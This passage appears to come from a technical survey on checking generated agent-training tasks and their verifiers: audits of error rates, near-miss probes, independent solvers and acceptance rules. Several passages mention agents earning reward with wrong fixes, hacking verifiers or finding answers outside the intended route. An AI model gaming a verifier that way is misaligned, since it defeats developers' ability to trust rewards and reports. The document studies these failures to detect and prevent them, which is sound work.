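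Finding a false fail requires a second correct result that differs from the reference. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written verifiers that had wrongly rejected valid solutions. For 8 of them, the agents that wrote them had tested only the kinds of solution that the faulty check accepted, so they never saw the fault. For the other 8, no correct example had fully passed while the agent was writing the verifier. The basic check would have caught these 8 verifiers but not the first 8.

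Model-written tests vary widely in how often they reject correct work by someone else. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct implementation by a human programmer. *CLI-Universe* reports a much higher pass rate, 91%, for the official solutions of Terminal-Bench 2. In both cases, the model that wrote the tests had not seen the solution. If a builder tunes the solution and the verifier to each other, the pass rate will be near 100%, but it will no longer measure how often the tests reject correct work by someone else.

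### Error rates in generated tasks

*X-Coder* (2026) is one of the few papers in which people checked generated tasks that had already passed validation. It generates programming-contest problems with solutions and tests, and selects the expected outputs by a vote among several solutions. Its researchers examined 150 tasks by hand and judged 90.0% of the problems well defined, 87.3% of the reference solutions correct and 87.3% of the expected outputs correct.

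About one in eight of the 150 sampled tasks had a wrong solution, so the true share is plausibly between 8% and 19%. Of the wrong expected outputs, 94% came from problems that did not specify an input and output format and whose tests expected an empty output. A simple filter now removes such tasks. If the sample is representative, the remaining errors in expected outputs would affect under 1% of tasks.

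For terminal tasks, *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports an audit of 150 of the 1,530 tasks that a pipeline generated from recordings of people working on the command line. Three of the researchers first wrote down what the person in the recording was trying to do, and only then read the task. By majority vote, 136 tasks (90.7%) kept that purpose and 14 drifted from it. This figure measures how faithful the tasks are to the recordings more than whether they are correct, because a drifted task may still be sound if its instruction and verifier drifted together, and a faithful one may still have a weak verifier.

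Pan and colleagues had a model review 50 tasks from each of several pipelines against the 19 criteria that Terminal-Bench uses for new tasks. Their own tasks scored highest, with 66% to 72% compliance. The criteria include novelty and difficulty as well as sound verification, so these figures don't measure how many tasks were broken.

### Error rates in partly generated tasks

SWE-smith and R2E-Gym are two widely used training sets that combine human and machine work. SWE-smith uses inserted bugs and R2E-Gym uses real code changes, but in both, a model wrote the issues, the reports that serve as instructions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many runs from these sets earned their reward with a wrong fix. The figures here come from the November 2026 version.

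For SWE-smith, Rajan started with the 5,016 successful trajectories that Yang and colleagues had used for fine-tuning, and recovered the submitted code change from 3,973 of them. In 280, the change matched the reference fix and needed no further testing. From the rest, Rajan took one run per task in 12 projects. For each run, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on several inputs and marked which inputs the issue described. Rajan executed this program on the reference fix and the submitted change and compared the outputs, which gave a usable comparison for 873 runs.

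| Outcome among 873 passing SWE-smith runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix by a model | 60 | 6.9% |

The drop from 19.4% to 6.9% shows that a fix can differ from the reference without being wrong. Of the 169 differing runs, the reviewing model classified 91 as harmless, for example because only the order or formatting of the output had changed, and 18 as undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the submitted change followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. Those tasks had passed the basic check even though their instructions and reference solutions disagreed.

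No human labelled any of these cases. A different model, which did not see the first model's verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and marked 32 other fixes as wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either model's verdict is enough. The comparison programs could also miss differences, and the 12 projects were not a random sample. Rajan later searched the remaining trajectories, which brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, or 6.5% of the 5,016.

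In R2E-Gym, 81 of 485 comparable runs (16.7%) differed from the reference on a case in the issue, and the model reviewer judged 26 (5.4%) to be wrong fixes. The two sets gave similar results, although the R2E-Gym sample covered only five projects.

These rates are shares of passing runs, not of flawed tasks, so a task with a weak verifier doesn't add to the count if the solver happened to fix the bug properly. The rates also don't measure false fails, because Rajan looked only at runs that had passed.

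### Error rates in tasks mined from real projects

The largest audits cover tasks built entirely from people's work: a real issue, the code change that resolved it, and the tests that came with the change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set of such tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). Two models from different companies read every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix.

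By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) rejected a correct fix. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour the issue had not asked for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. In one task, adding one sentence that stated the missing requirement raised a small model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

Models judged whether an alternative fix was reasonable, so the human spot checks matter. Two of the researchers examined 45 suspected checks without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the project settled the detail, so the 55% may be somewhat high. It is unlikely to be an artefact, though, because human annotators in a separate study had marked some of the same tasks as mismatched, and the audit found flaws in 82% of those, compared with 37% of the others.

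Zhang and colleagues also found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, almost four times Rajan's rate for SWE-smith. However, they counted a patch as wrong if it broke anything that had worked before, whether or not the issue mentioned it, while Rajan counted only failures on cases in the issue. The patches in the SWE-Gym audit also came from a small, untrained model. Two of the researchers each checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches; one confirmed that 10 were wrong and the other confirmed 12, which would put the rate nearer 17% to 21%.

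A stricter count on mined tasks gives a much lower rate. Rajan examined 384 rewarded runs from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces collection and confirmed 9 wrong fixes (2.3%). Rajan calls this a lower bound because the review left out runs that differed only on cases outside the issue and runs that only one of two models had called wrong.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, published in July 2026, used the most human labour. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark, which developers use to measure models rather than train them. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents with access to the project investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the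 other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no further review. The filter relies on failed attempts, so it finds false fails more easily than false passes, which look like successes.

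*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), from the benchmark's makers, reports that 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) were repaired or removed. This is higher than OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks but does not contradict it, because a task can deserve an edit without being broken.

Human screening did not prevent such flaws in SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark. Three annotators rated each task, partly on whether its tests might reject valid solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI later reviewed 138 of the tasks, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be affected.

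None of these percentages applies directly to fully generated tasks. The people who wrote the issue and tests for a mined task could talk to each other and had no need to make the issue complete, so unstated requirements are common. A model that writes a whole task can list every tested detail in the instruction. It can also misread its own plan in the same way in every part of the task, which is less likely when the issue, the fix and the tests have different authors. Generated tasks may well have fewer hidden requirements and more mistakes shared across their parts, but no study has audited mined and generated tasks by the same method.

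### The flawed share after filtering

A builder can work out how much a check improves a set of tasks from three numbers. Let p be the share of candidates that are flawed, a the share of flawed candidates that pass the check, and b the share of sound candidates that pass. The flawed share of the admitted tasks is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If p = 0.4, a = 0.15 and b = 0.9, then 400 of 1,000 candidates are flawed and 600 are sound. The check passes 60 of the flawed candidates and 540 of the sound ones. The builder admits 600 tasks, of which 60 are flawed, so the check reduces the flawed share from 40% to 10%.

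The values of a and b affect the share of flawed tasks among those that pass only through their ratio. If a check passes half as many sound tasks and half as many flawed ones, the resulting set is smaller but has the same share of flawed tasks.

| Flawed share of candidates (p) | a = 0.05 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.45 | a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 40% | 3.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 40% |
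| 60% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 42.9% | 60% |

The table uses b = 0.9 throughout. In the last column, flawed tasks pass as often as sound ones, so the check doesn't change the share of tasks that are flawed.

The value of a depends on the kind of flaw. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, report that only 48.6% of the tasks on their raw generated websites were feasible. If a task needs a page or button that does not exist, its reference solution cannot finish, so a is close to zero and the basic check removes nearly all such tasks. For a shared mistake or an unstated requirement, a is about as high as b. Suppose that, of the 40% of candidates that are flawed, half cannot run (a = 0) and half have a shared mistake (a = 0.9). The average a is then 0.45, and a quarter of the admitted tasks are flawed, all with a shared mistake that the check cannot detect.

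Repair can also raise a. If a flawed task has a 15% chance of passing each time, and a model gets five more attempts after the first failure but never corrects the flaw, the chance that the task eventually passes is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. Nearly every sound task passes too, and flawed tasks make up 29% of the admitted set instead of 10%. This is a pessimistic case, because many repairs do correct the flaw.

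The builder normally sees only the overall pass rate, which is 60% in the worked example. The rate would also be 60% if flawed and sound candidates each passed 60% of the time, but then 40% of the admitted tasks would be flawed. To tell the two situations apart, the builder needs evidence from outside the check, such as a sample reviewed by people or attempts by solvers that have not seen the reference solution.

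## Further checks: wrong results, independent solvers and repeated attempts

To find flaws that get past the basic check, a builder has to test more results, compare the instruction with the tests, or give the task to solvers that have never seen the reference solution. Each of these checks misses some flaws that another catches.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong results | Tests that check too little | Unstated requirements, and errors nobody thought of | A model call and a few verifier executions |
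| Many solutions against many tests | Wrong expected values, tests that everything passes | Mistakes that most of the solutions and tests share | Dozens of model calls, up to hundreds of executions |
| Review by a model | Unstated requirements, contradictions, visible answers | Whatever the reviewer misreads | A few model calls |
| Solver attempts | Tasks that only the reference solution can pass | Tests that check too little | Several full agent runs |

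### Results that are wrong on purpose

A *near-miss* is a result that looks like a finished job but breaks one requirement of the instruction. If the verifier gives it full reward, the tests check too little.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) use near-misses to help decide whether to accept desktop tasks, in which an agent operates ordinary applications by mouse and keyboard. Four different language models work in sequence. The first writes the instruction and a specification that lists file names, values and success conditions. The second creates the starting state. The third reads the specification, inspects the starting state and writes the verifier. The fourth constructs a correct final state and several near-misses. It makes the near-misses mainly by changing a value in one operation, leaving an operation out or stopping partway through it.

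The software then runs the verifier on all of these states. Let r be the reward, e₀ the starting state, e⁺ the correct final state and eₖ⁻ the k-th near-miss. The software accepts the task only if

r(e₀) = 0, r(e⁺) = 1, and r(eₖ⁻) < 1 for every k.

The first two conditions resemble the basic check, except that e⁺ comes from a model that did not write the verifier. They cover only states, so they do not show that an agent can reach e⁺ by using the applications.

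Two near-misses for the log example show what the third condition adds. Suppose the builder gives no reward if the log has been altered, and otherwise gives a third of the reward for each of the other three checks that passes.

- **Wrong count:** the report counts every line that contains the word ERROR, including the INFO message "retrying after ERROR 502". That message falls on a day with real errors, so the report has the right number of rows.
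- **Altered log:** the report is correct, but the script that produced it deleted all the other lines from app.log.

| Verifier | Untouched start | Correct report | Wrong count | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Checks the number of rows but not the counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does not check the log | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Stores counts from a reference script that miscounts | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

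All four verifiers pass the basic check. In the last row, the reference script produces the wrong count and still scores 1. The rule with near-misses rejects the three flawed verifiers, but only because the near-misses match the flaws. A report that leaves out a day would not have exposed the missing check on the counts or the missing check on the log.

The last row matters most because the verifier and the reference solution contain the same mistake. The near-miss reveals it only if its author knows that the INFO line does not count. An author who misread the instruction the same way would label the wrong count as correct. Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by using different models, but all of them depend on one specification, so an error in it affects every part.

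How the builder makes the near-misses also matters. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks that span several services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time. The software takes the expected outcomes from the reference execution, then tests the verifier on results with omitted operations or incorrect values. If the reference is wrong, a near-miss made by altering it usually has a second error, so the verifier rightly rejects it without revealing the original mistake.

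In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the verification rules from the task and environment specification before any solver runs, instead of copying the expected result from a finished solution. A separate solver then attempts the task with only the public instruction and tools. If it succeeds, the software replays its run from the starting state and tests whether the verifier rejects incorrect and incomplete outcomes. Writing the rules first keeps the solver's mistakes out of them, but a mistake in the specification can still carry over.

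When a condition fails, Kang and colleagues send the evidence only to the model that wrote the verifier, so the repair can't make the instruction easier. The model rewrites the verifier, and the software generates new near-misses and repeats the validation until the task passes or the repair budget runs out. But a supposed near-miss may be acceptable. For example, if one lists the days in descending order and the instruction doesn't specify an order, the task can pass only if the model makes the verifier stricter than the instruction. Generating new near-misses in each round offers some protection, because the next set may not contain the same error.

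A near-miss is also only a final state, and a solver that overwrites app.log and later restores it leaves the same final state as one that never touched it. Kang and colleagues face this problem in the safety versions of their tasks, where an agent must avoid hazards such as a fake website. The software checks for the hazard after every step and counts a run that triggers it as unsafe, even if the agent later restores the visible state.

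An agent may find weaknesses that whoever wrote the near-misses did not anticipate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using an agent this way and removing every task it hacked. This search takes at least one full agent run per task, whereas a prepared near-miss requires only one more execution of the verifier.

### Correct results in another form

Testing a verifier on near-misses can't reveal false fails, and tightening it until it rejects every near-miss may create them. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on a computer-use agent, therefore adds a second kind of test. Besides changing a successful state into a plausible but incorrect one that the verifier should reject, it constructs a different legitimate completion that the verifier should accept.

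For the log task, the second probe could write the same report with quotation marks around each value. The CSV format allows the quotation marks, and the instruction does not forbid them. A verifier that reads the file with a CSV parser gives this report full reward, but one that compares lines of text with a stored file rejects it.

The faults in *VerifierBench* suggest that alternative solutions should vary in answer format and in the files they touch, as well as in method. Of the eight overly strict verifiers that had passed their authors' own tests, five rejected a permitted way of representing the answer, and three rejected legitimate edits because they protected source files too broadly. The cases were chosen to explain known failures, so they do not show how common each fault is.

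*UI-Mate* first splits the verifier's verdict into a separate result for each requirement, which shows where a probe went wrong. Repairs can change the starting state, the reference result, the verifier or, if the goal is ambiguous, the instruction. After each repair, the task must pass the basic check and both probes again, so a stricter test that fixes a false pass on one probe is rejected if it causes a false fail on the other.

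Constructing an alternative correct result is harder than constructing a wrong one. The builder must be sure that it satisfies the whole instruction, and may have to do the job a second time by another method. One alternative also tests only one way that correct results can differ. For example, the report with quotation marks doesn't test whether the check accepts rows in a different order.

### Many solutions against many tests

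A builder can have a model write many solutions and many sets of tests, then run each solution against each set, instead of designing right and wrong results. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in EvoSyn, a pipeline described in *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis*. No solutions are labeled correct in advance, so the software has to infer both the good solutions and the good tests from the pattern of passes and failures.

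Their initial scoring rule gave higher scores to solutions that passed more tests, and to tests that more solutions passed, so a test that accepted every solution would score well. The researchers had a model revise the rule over 20 rounds. In the best version, a solution's score is the number of test sets it passes. A test set's score is the difference in score between the solutions that pass it and those that fail it, which measures how well the set separates strong solutions from weak ones.

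Suppose three solutions to the log task are run against four sets of tests. Two solutions count correctly and one counts every line containing ERROR. Two test sets expect the right counts, one expects the wrong counts, and one checks only the header. The correct solutions each pass three sets and the other solution passes two. The sets with the right counts therefore score 3 − 2 = 1, and the set with the wrong counts scores 2 − 3 = −1. All three solutions pass the header test, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The software keeps a set with the right counts. If two sets had expected the wrong counts and only one the right ones, the software would have kept a set with the wrong counts.

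To measure how often the rule chooses well, Du and colleagues applied it to problems that already had human-written tests. They counted a success only if the top-ranked solution passed the human tests, and the human tests and the selected tests gave the same verdicts on the best and worst solutions. The best rule succeeded on about 59% of the problems, compared with 48% for the initial rule. The 59% may be a little high, because the researchers chose the best rule by its score on these same problems.

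The number of executions grows with the number of solutions multiplied by the number of tests. The table shows Du and colleagues' results from 1,250 generated programming problems.

| Solutions and test sets per problem | Executions per problem | Problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 108 |
| 8 and 8 | 64 | 172 |
| 16 and 16 | 256 | 231 |

Running sixteen times as many executions roughly doubled the yield, but the filter still dropped more than four-fifths of the problems. It dropped some only because they were too easy to produce any difference between tests. When the researchers relaxed the rule that removes those, they recovered 25 problems, nearly all trivial.

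The selected tests made better training material. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 16.5% of a programming benchmark before training. Reinforcement learning on the 231 problems raised this to 24.8% with the selected tests and 21.1% with a randomly chosen test set for each problem. Only the tests differed, so they account for the 3.7-point gap. For two other small models, the gaps were 2.1 and 4.6 points.

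Agreement between solutions is good evidence only when their errors are independent. An earlier method, CodeT, explicitly assumes that solutions and tests are independent samples and that two incorrect solutions rarely behave alike. If so, the largest group of solutions that behave alike is probably correct.

Suppose each of 16 solutions has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that more than half are wrong is about 2.6%, and it falls further with more solutions. Now suppose instead that 30% of tasks contain a phrase that the model always misreads. On those tasks all 16 solutions are wrong in the same way, so the majority is wrong on 30% of tasks no matter how many solutions the builder collects. In both cases, 30% of solutions are wrong on average. The builder cannot tell which case applies just by seeing 16 solutions agree.

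The INFO line in the log example is this sort of trap, because searching for the word ERROR is the obvious shortcut. Models from different companies may make the same mistake. A builder can make the solutions less alike by varying the models and methods, but should still treat their agreement as weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of fully independent solutions.

Filtering tasks by agreement can also remove sound ones. *SynCo* (2026), which trains the model that writes tasks together with the model that solves them, drops a task if independent solutions do not sufficiently support its reference answer. On a hard task, most solutions may be wrong even though the reference is right.

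### Review by a model

A model that reads the whole task package can compare the instruction with the tests and find mismatches. For example, the instruction might specify days in New York time while the verifier stores them in UTC, or a test might require an order that the instruction doesn't specify.

*T1* (2026), which trains terminal agents by reinforcement learning, gives its reviewer a weighted scoring scheme. The largest single weight, 20%, goes to agreement between the instruction and the verifier. Criteria for the fairness and coverage of the tests total 25%, and those for the reference solution total another 25%. The remaining 30% goes to the instruction and the task's value for training. Hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution and verifiers too weak to confirm the goal each lead to rejection, even if the task's total score is high.

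In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) check generated desktop tasks by both reading and running them. Each task's verifier is a Python function. One model writes the task and its verifier, and a second reads both to check whether the instruction is clear and the verifier's logic is sound. A third acts in a live container to test whether the goal is reachable and the verifier scores the outcome correctly. The pipeline feeds any problems they find into the next attempt.

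The researchers then removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and measured how many of the resulting verifiers could execute.

| Pipeline | Verifiers that execute |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.5% |
| Without the rule-based validator | 86.2% |
| Without the model that makes repairs | 78.1% |
| Without the model that reviews tasks | 62.3% |

Removing the reviewing model worsened results the most. However, the results measure whether a verifier runs, and execution already catches verifiers that do not. They do not show how well the reviewer detects unstated requirements or missing checks.

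In a human audit of the verifier, experts examined 160 runs on generated tasks, ten for each of 16 kinds of application, and their judgments matched the verifier's on 82.5% of them. They judged 117 runs successful, of which the verifier had rejected 17 (15%), and 43 unsuccessful, of which it had accepted 11 (26%). About one in ten of the runs that received the reward were therefore unsuccessful. The verifier rejected four out of ten correct runs on tasks about operating-system settings but made no mistakes on two of the scientific programs. These differences are rough because there were only ten runs for each application.

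Lv and colleagues report that each accepted task cost 93 cents to $1.01 and took an average of 222 seconds to produce. The cost is about six times the 17 cents that Cheng and colleagues spent on a finished terminal task, although the kinds of task differ and neither figure isolates the cost of the review.

A reviewing model makes mistakes, so a builder can use its verdict to find tasks that need attention rather than to make the final decision. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes how the generated verifier, a language model that reads the record, and an agent each judge every trial run. Disagreement between them helps identify verifiers that need revision. The agent is too expensive for routine scoring, so the developers use it only while building tasks. During reinforcement learning, the repaired verifier alone gives the reward.

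### Runs with and without the necessary information

Reading a task does not always reveal whether a solver can get around its intended difficulty, but comparing two runs can test this directly. *SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that should require *skills*, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can consult. After the reference solution has passed and a model has reviewed the package, a solver attempts the task once with the skills and once without them, with everything else unchanged. The task goes forward only if the solver scores higher with the skills.

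If the answer is in another folder, the solver can find it with or without the skills, so the two scores tend to be equal. The test also catches tasks so easy or so general that the skills make no difference. It can't show whether the verifier is right, because a flawed verifier can also give higher scores to runs that use the skills. When a task has two or three skills, the test shows only that the set as a whole helps, so one of them may be useless.

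A single pair of runs is noisy. Suppose the verifier returns only 0 or 1, so a task passes when the run with the skills succeeds and the run without them fails. If a solver succeeds half the time with or without the skills, the task still passes 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If the skills raise the success rate from 30% to 70%, the task passes only 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 49% of the time. Repeating the comparison several times and requiring a clear difference would reduce both errors, but would require more agent runs.

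The same idea works for tasks without skills. In the log example, a builder could replace app.log with an empty file. A solver that still produces the right counts must have found them somewhere else.

Tan and colleagues also tested the combined effect of their checks. They generated a comparable set of tasks and trajectories without verification or repair, then fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on each set. Training on the verified set raised the model's average score on all four benchmarks, while training on the unverified set lowered it on all four. The two resulting models differed by 11.9 to 24.6 points. This is strong evidence for checking the data, but the unverified set lacked checks on both tasks and trajectories, so the result does not show which checks produced the gain.

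### Attempts by independent solvers

A solver that has not seen the reference solution may read the instruction differently, use another method and format its answer another way. If its result passes, the verifier accepts at least one result that did not come from the task's author.

Yu and colleagues use this test as the last step in CrossEnv. The software resets the services and replays the reference actions, which must pass every verification rule. An agent then makes five independent attempts with only the instruction and the available tools. The researchers keep the task if at least two attempts succeed.

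Tan and colleagues also run five attempts, but to catch tasks that are too easy. If at least three attempts earn full reward, the task goes back for repair. The two rules treat the same task very differently. The table gives the chance that a task meets each rule, for a solver whose attempts succeed independently with a fixed probability.

| Solver's true pass rate | At least two of five succeed | At most two of five succeed |
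|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 99% |
| 20% | 26% | 94% |
| 30% | 47% | 84% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% |
| 80% | 99% | 6% |

CrossEnv's rule rejects about three-quarters of the sound tasks that its solver completes 20% of the time, but it nearly always removes tasks that accept only the reference result. Requiring one success instead of two would keep 67% of the tasks with a 20% pass rate. It would also admit more tasks that a solver passed by luck, for instance by guessing an output format that the instruction never specified.

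Successful attempts do little to rule out false passes, however, because a weak verifier makes success more likely. If the log task gives full reward to any file called report.csv, all five attempts will probably pass. A shared misreading can also go undetected. In the version that requires New York time but stores UTC counts, only solvers that forget the conversion earn full reward. If 40% of attempts forget it, there is a 66% chance that at least two of five succeed, and the builder then admits a flawed task because of wrong answers. Someone should therefore inspect some successful runs as well as count them.

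Comparing solvers of different strength can also help check a verifier. Lv and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two samples of their generated tasks, each containing 150 tasks. The small model passed 12.6% and 14.0% of the tasks, and the stronger one passed 52.6% and 50.0%. A verifier that accepted or rejected almost everything would have given both models similar pass rates, so the gap suggests that the rewards largely follow ability. It does not show whether the tasks that the stronger model failed, about half of the total, are sound.

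Five attempts are expensive compared with the earlier checks. Cheng and colleagues paid 7 cents to record one run. At that price, five attempts add 35 cents per task, twice the total cost of one of their finished tasks. A builder who already plans to collect trajectories can recover part of the cost by reusing the successful runs.

### When no solver passes

A task that every solver fails may be hard or broken, and the rewards are the same in both cases. A few attempts are often not enough to tell which it is. If a solver's true pass rate is 5%, the probability that every attempt fails is 66% for eight attempts (0.95⁸) and about 4% for 64 attempts (0.95⁶⁴). At a pass rate of 1%, even 64 attempts all fail 53% of the time.

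When every attempt at a task fails, the chance that the task is broken also depends on how common broken tasks are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 admitted tasks are impossible to pass, and of the 900 sound ones, 180 have a pass rate of 5% and 720 have a pass rate of 50%. After eight attempts per task, about 222 tasks would have no successes, and 45% of those would be broken. After 64 attempts, about 107 would have no successes, and 94% of those would be broken.

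The builder can run eight attempts on every task, then 56 more only on the tasks that remain unsolved. This takes at most about 20,400 runs in total, compared with 64,000 for running all 64 attempts on every task. At 7 cents per run, that is roughly $1,400 instead of $4,500.

The calculation treats attempts as independent and the pass rate as a property of the task, but the rate also depends on the solver and its limits. Lv and colleagues stop each attempt after 50 turns, so a sound task that needs 60 turns would never pass. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail all 64 attempts, just as it would fail eight. Using some of the extra runs to try a stronger model or a longer limit is usually better than repeating the same attempt.

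The builder can learn more from failed runs than their rewards alone show. If the verifier reports each requirement separately, as in *UI-Mate*, the builder can see whether the solvers fail in the same place. If eight solvers stop at different stages of a long job, the task is probably hard. If seven of them submit identical counts for the log and all fail the same check, the stored counts may be wrong. But the seven solvers could also have counted the same misleading INFO line, so the builder has to compare the disputed value with the instruction.

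*UI-Mate* applies a similar test to groups of tasks. If an operation has plenty of tasks but solvers rarely succeed on them, the developers treat this as a sign of defects in the tasks or the environment. The operation may just be difficult, but the test helps them decide where to look first.

Luo and colleagues give the most careful procedure for deciding that a task is impossible. They study whether agents know when to stop, so they need pairs of tasks with the same instruction, one possible and one impossible. In one pair, an agent must decide whether to postpone outdoor work, based partly on whether the chance of rain exceeds 40%. In the impossible version, the forecast omits the chance of rain and no other tool provides it.

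The researchers do not accept a solver's failure as proof that a task is impossible. They require a specific obstacle, such as the missing figure, and search for other permitted ways around it. They reverse the change and confirm that the task becomes solvable again. They also make irrelevant changes as a control and check that these have no effect.

A builder can use the same steps on a task that nobody has solved. In the New York version of the log task, the builder might notice that the solvers' reports differ from the stored counts only for errors logged shortly after midnight UTC, which suggests that the missing conversion is the cause. New attempts should pass once the builder corrects the reference script and the stored counts. If they do, the task was broken and is now usable.

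If the builder finds no obstacle, it remains unclear whether the task is sound. Lv and colleagues avoid this question by measuring the model's pass rate before reinforcement learning and dropping tasks outside a range such as 10% to 90%. This saves computing on tasks that would give no training signal, but it also removes sound tasks at the edge of the model's ability, and over repeated rounds it can shift the set towards easier tasks. A builder can instead set unsolved tasks aside and try them again with the next, stronger model. If that model passes a task even once, the builder can inspect the run to see whether it solved the task correctly or fooled the verifier.

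## Requiring full success or accepting any positive reward

When a builder tests a new task by running it, the reward is often between 0 and 1, and the builder has to decide whether that is enough to admit the task. Some pipelines require a reward of 1, some set a lower threshold, and a few accept any reward above 0. This section covers only whether the task enters the set, not whether the run becomes a training example.

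### Four rules

Let r be the reward of the run used for validation, and r₀ the reward of the do-nothing run.

| Rule | Condition | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | r = 1 | One final state satisfies every check |
| Threshold | r ≥ t, for a chosen t such as 0.6 | Checks worth at least t can be satisfied together |
| Better than doing nothing | r > r₀ | Something the run did raised the reward |
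| Any positive reward | r > 0 | The verifier ran and at least one check passed |

If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, the conditions r = 1, r ≥ t and r > 0 are equivalent, and r > r₀ adds only the requirement that the untouched environment must fail. Shi and colleagues use the binary form of r > r₀ as their acceptance formula. The choice between the four conditions therefore matters only when a task can give partial rewards or when its score has no fixed maximum.

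### Full success by a script

Requiring a reward of 1 adds little burden when a script makes the run. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites existing terminal tasks to suit the model about to be trained, and accepts a rewritten task only if its reference solution earns 1 under the generated tests. The paper compares four ways of prompting the generator. Each produced between 194 and 210 task folders to reach 100 accepted tasks, or about two folders per accepted task. All four used the same strict rule, so the comparison does not show the effect of a looser one.

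Wu and colleagues say that a reward of 1 shows only that the parts of the task are consistent with each other. They estimate difficulty separately, from the rewards the model earns during training. This separation addresses the common complaint that strict rules throw away hard tasks, because a script does not have to discover the solution and so can earn full reward on a task that every model fails.

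For example, the reference solutions to Li and colleagues' tasks all pass, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro often failed the later tasks. It had four attempts at each task in a sample, and completed 90% of those from the first round of task-writing and 2.5% of those from the fifteenth. The average share of checks it passed fell from 0.970 to 0.170.

These figures also suggest that if the model's runs had decided admission in the last round, requiring full success would have kept 2.5% of the sampled tasks. A threshold of one half would have kept hardly any more, because the model's partial credit was below half on 97.5% of them. Accepting any positive reward would have kept up to about nine in ten, since only about the lowest tenth earned nothing. Some of that credit may come from checks that the untouched workspace already passes.

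### Full success by a model

Many pipelines have no script to run. *CuES* (Mai, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore a piece of software, then uses a model to turn stretches of the recorded actions into tasks. OS-Genesis, an earlier system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, also explores first and derives the tasks afterwards. In CuES, each task comes with the list of actions it was derived from. A second agent attempts the task by following this list, deviating slightly where the environment requires it, for up to 30 steps and with three retries. A judging model then decides whether the run reached the goal and followed the list, and the task is kept only if the judge gives a reward of 1.

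With the default settings, 61.6% of the candidates passed on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and music, but only 16.7% passed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Because CuES builds its tasks from actions that an agent has already carried out, some of the failures probably came from mistakes by the second agent or the judge.

Before this step, a model rates its confidence in each candidate, and the pipeline drops those rated below a minimum. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 lifted the pass rate on AppWorld from 58.7% to 67.3% but lowered it on WebShop from 14.8% to 10.4%, so these ratings appear to be a poor substitute for attempting the tasks.

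Requiring full success rejects fewer sound tasks when the agent gets more attempts. A sound task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 20% chance of admission with one attempt, 49% with three and 89% with ten. Two builders who both require full success can therefore lose very different shares of their hard tasks if they allow different numbers of attempts.

### The rules applied to the log task

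Suppose the builder of the log task has no reference script and validates the task with a model's run. The stored counts are correct in the sound version of the task, but in the flawed version they wrongly include the INFO message that contains the word ERROR. Each of the four checks is again worth 0.25, and doing nothing earns 0.25.

| Validating run | Reward | r = 1 | r ≥ 0.6 | r > r₀ | r > 0 |
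|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound task, job finished | 1 | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Flawed task, run makes the same counting mistake | 1 | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Flawed task, careful run | 0.75 | Reject | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Sound task, run stops after writing the header | 0.75 | Reject | Admit | Admit | Admit |
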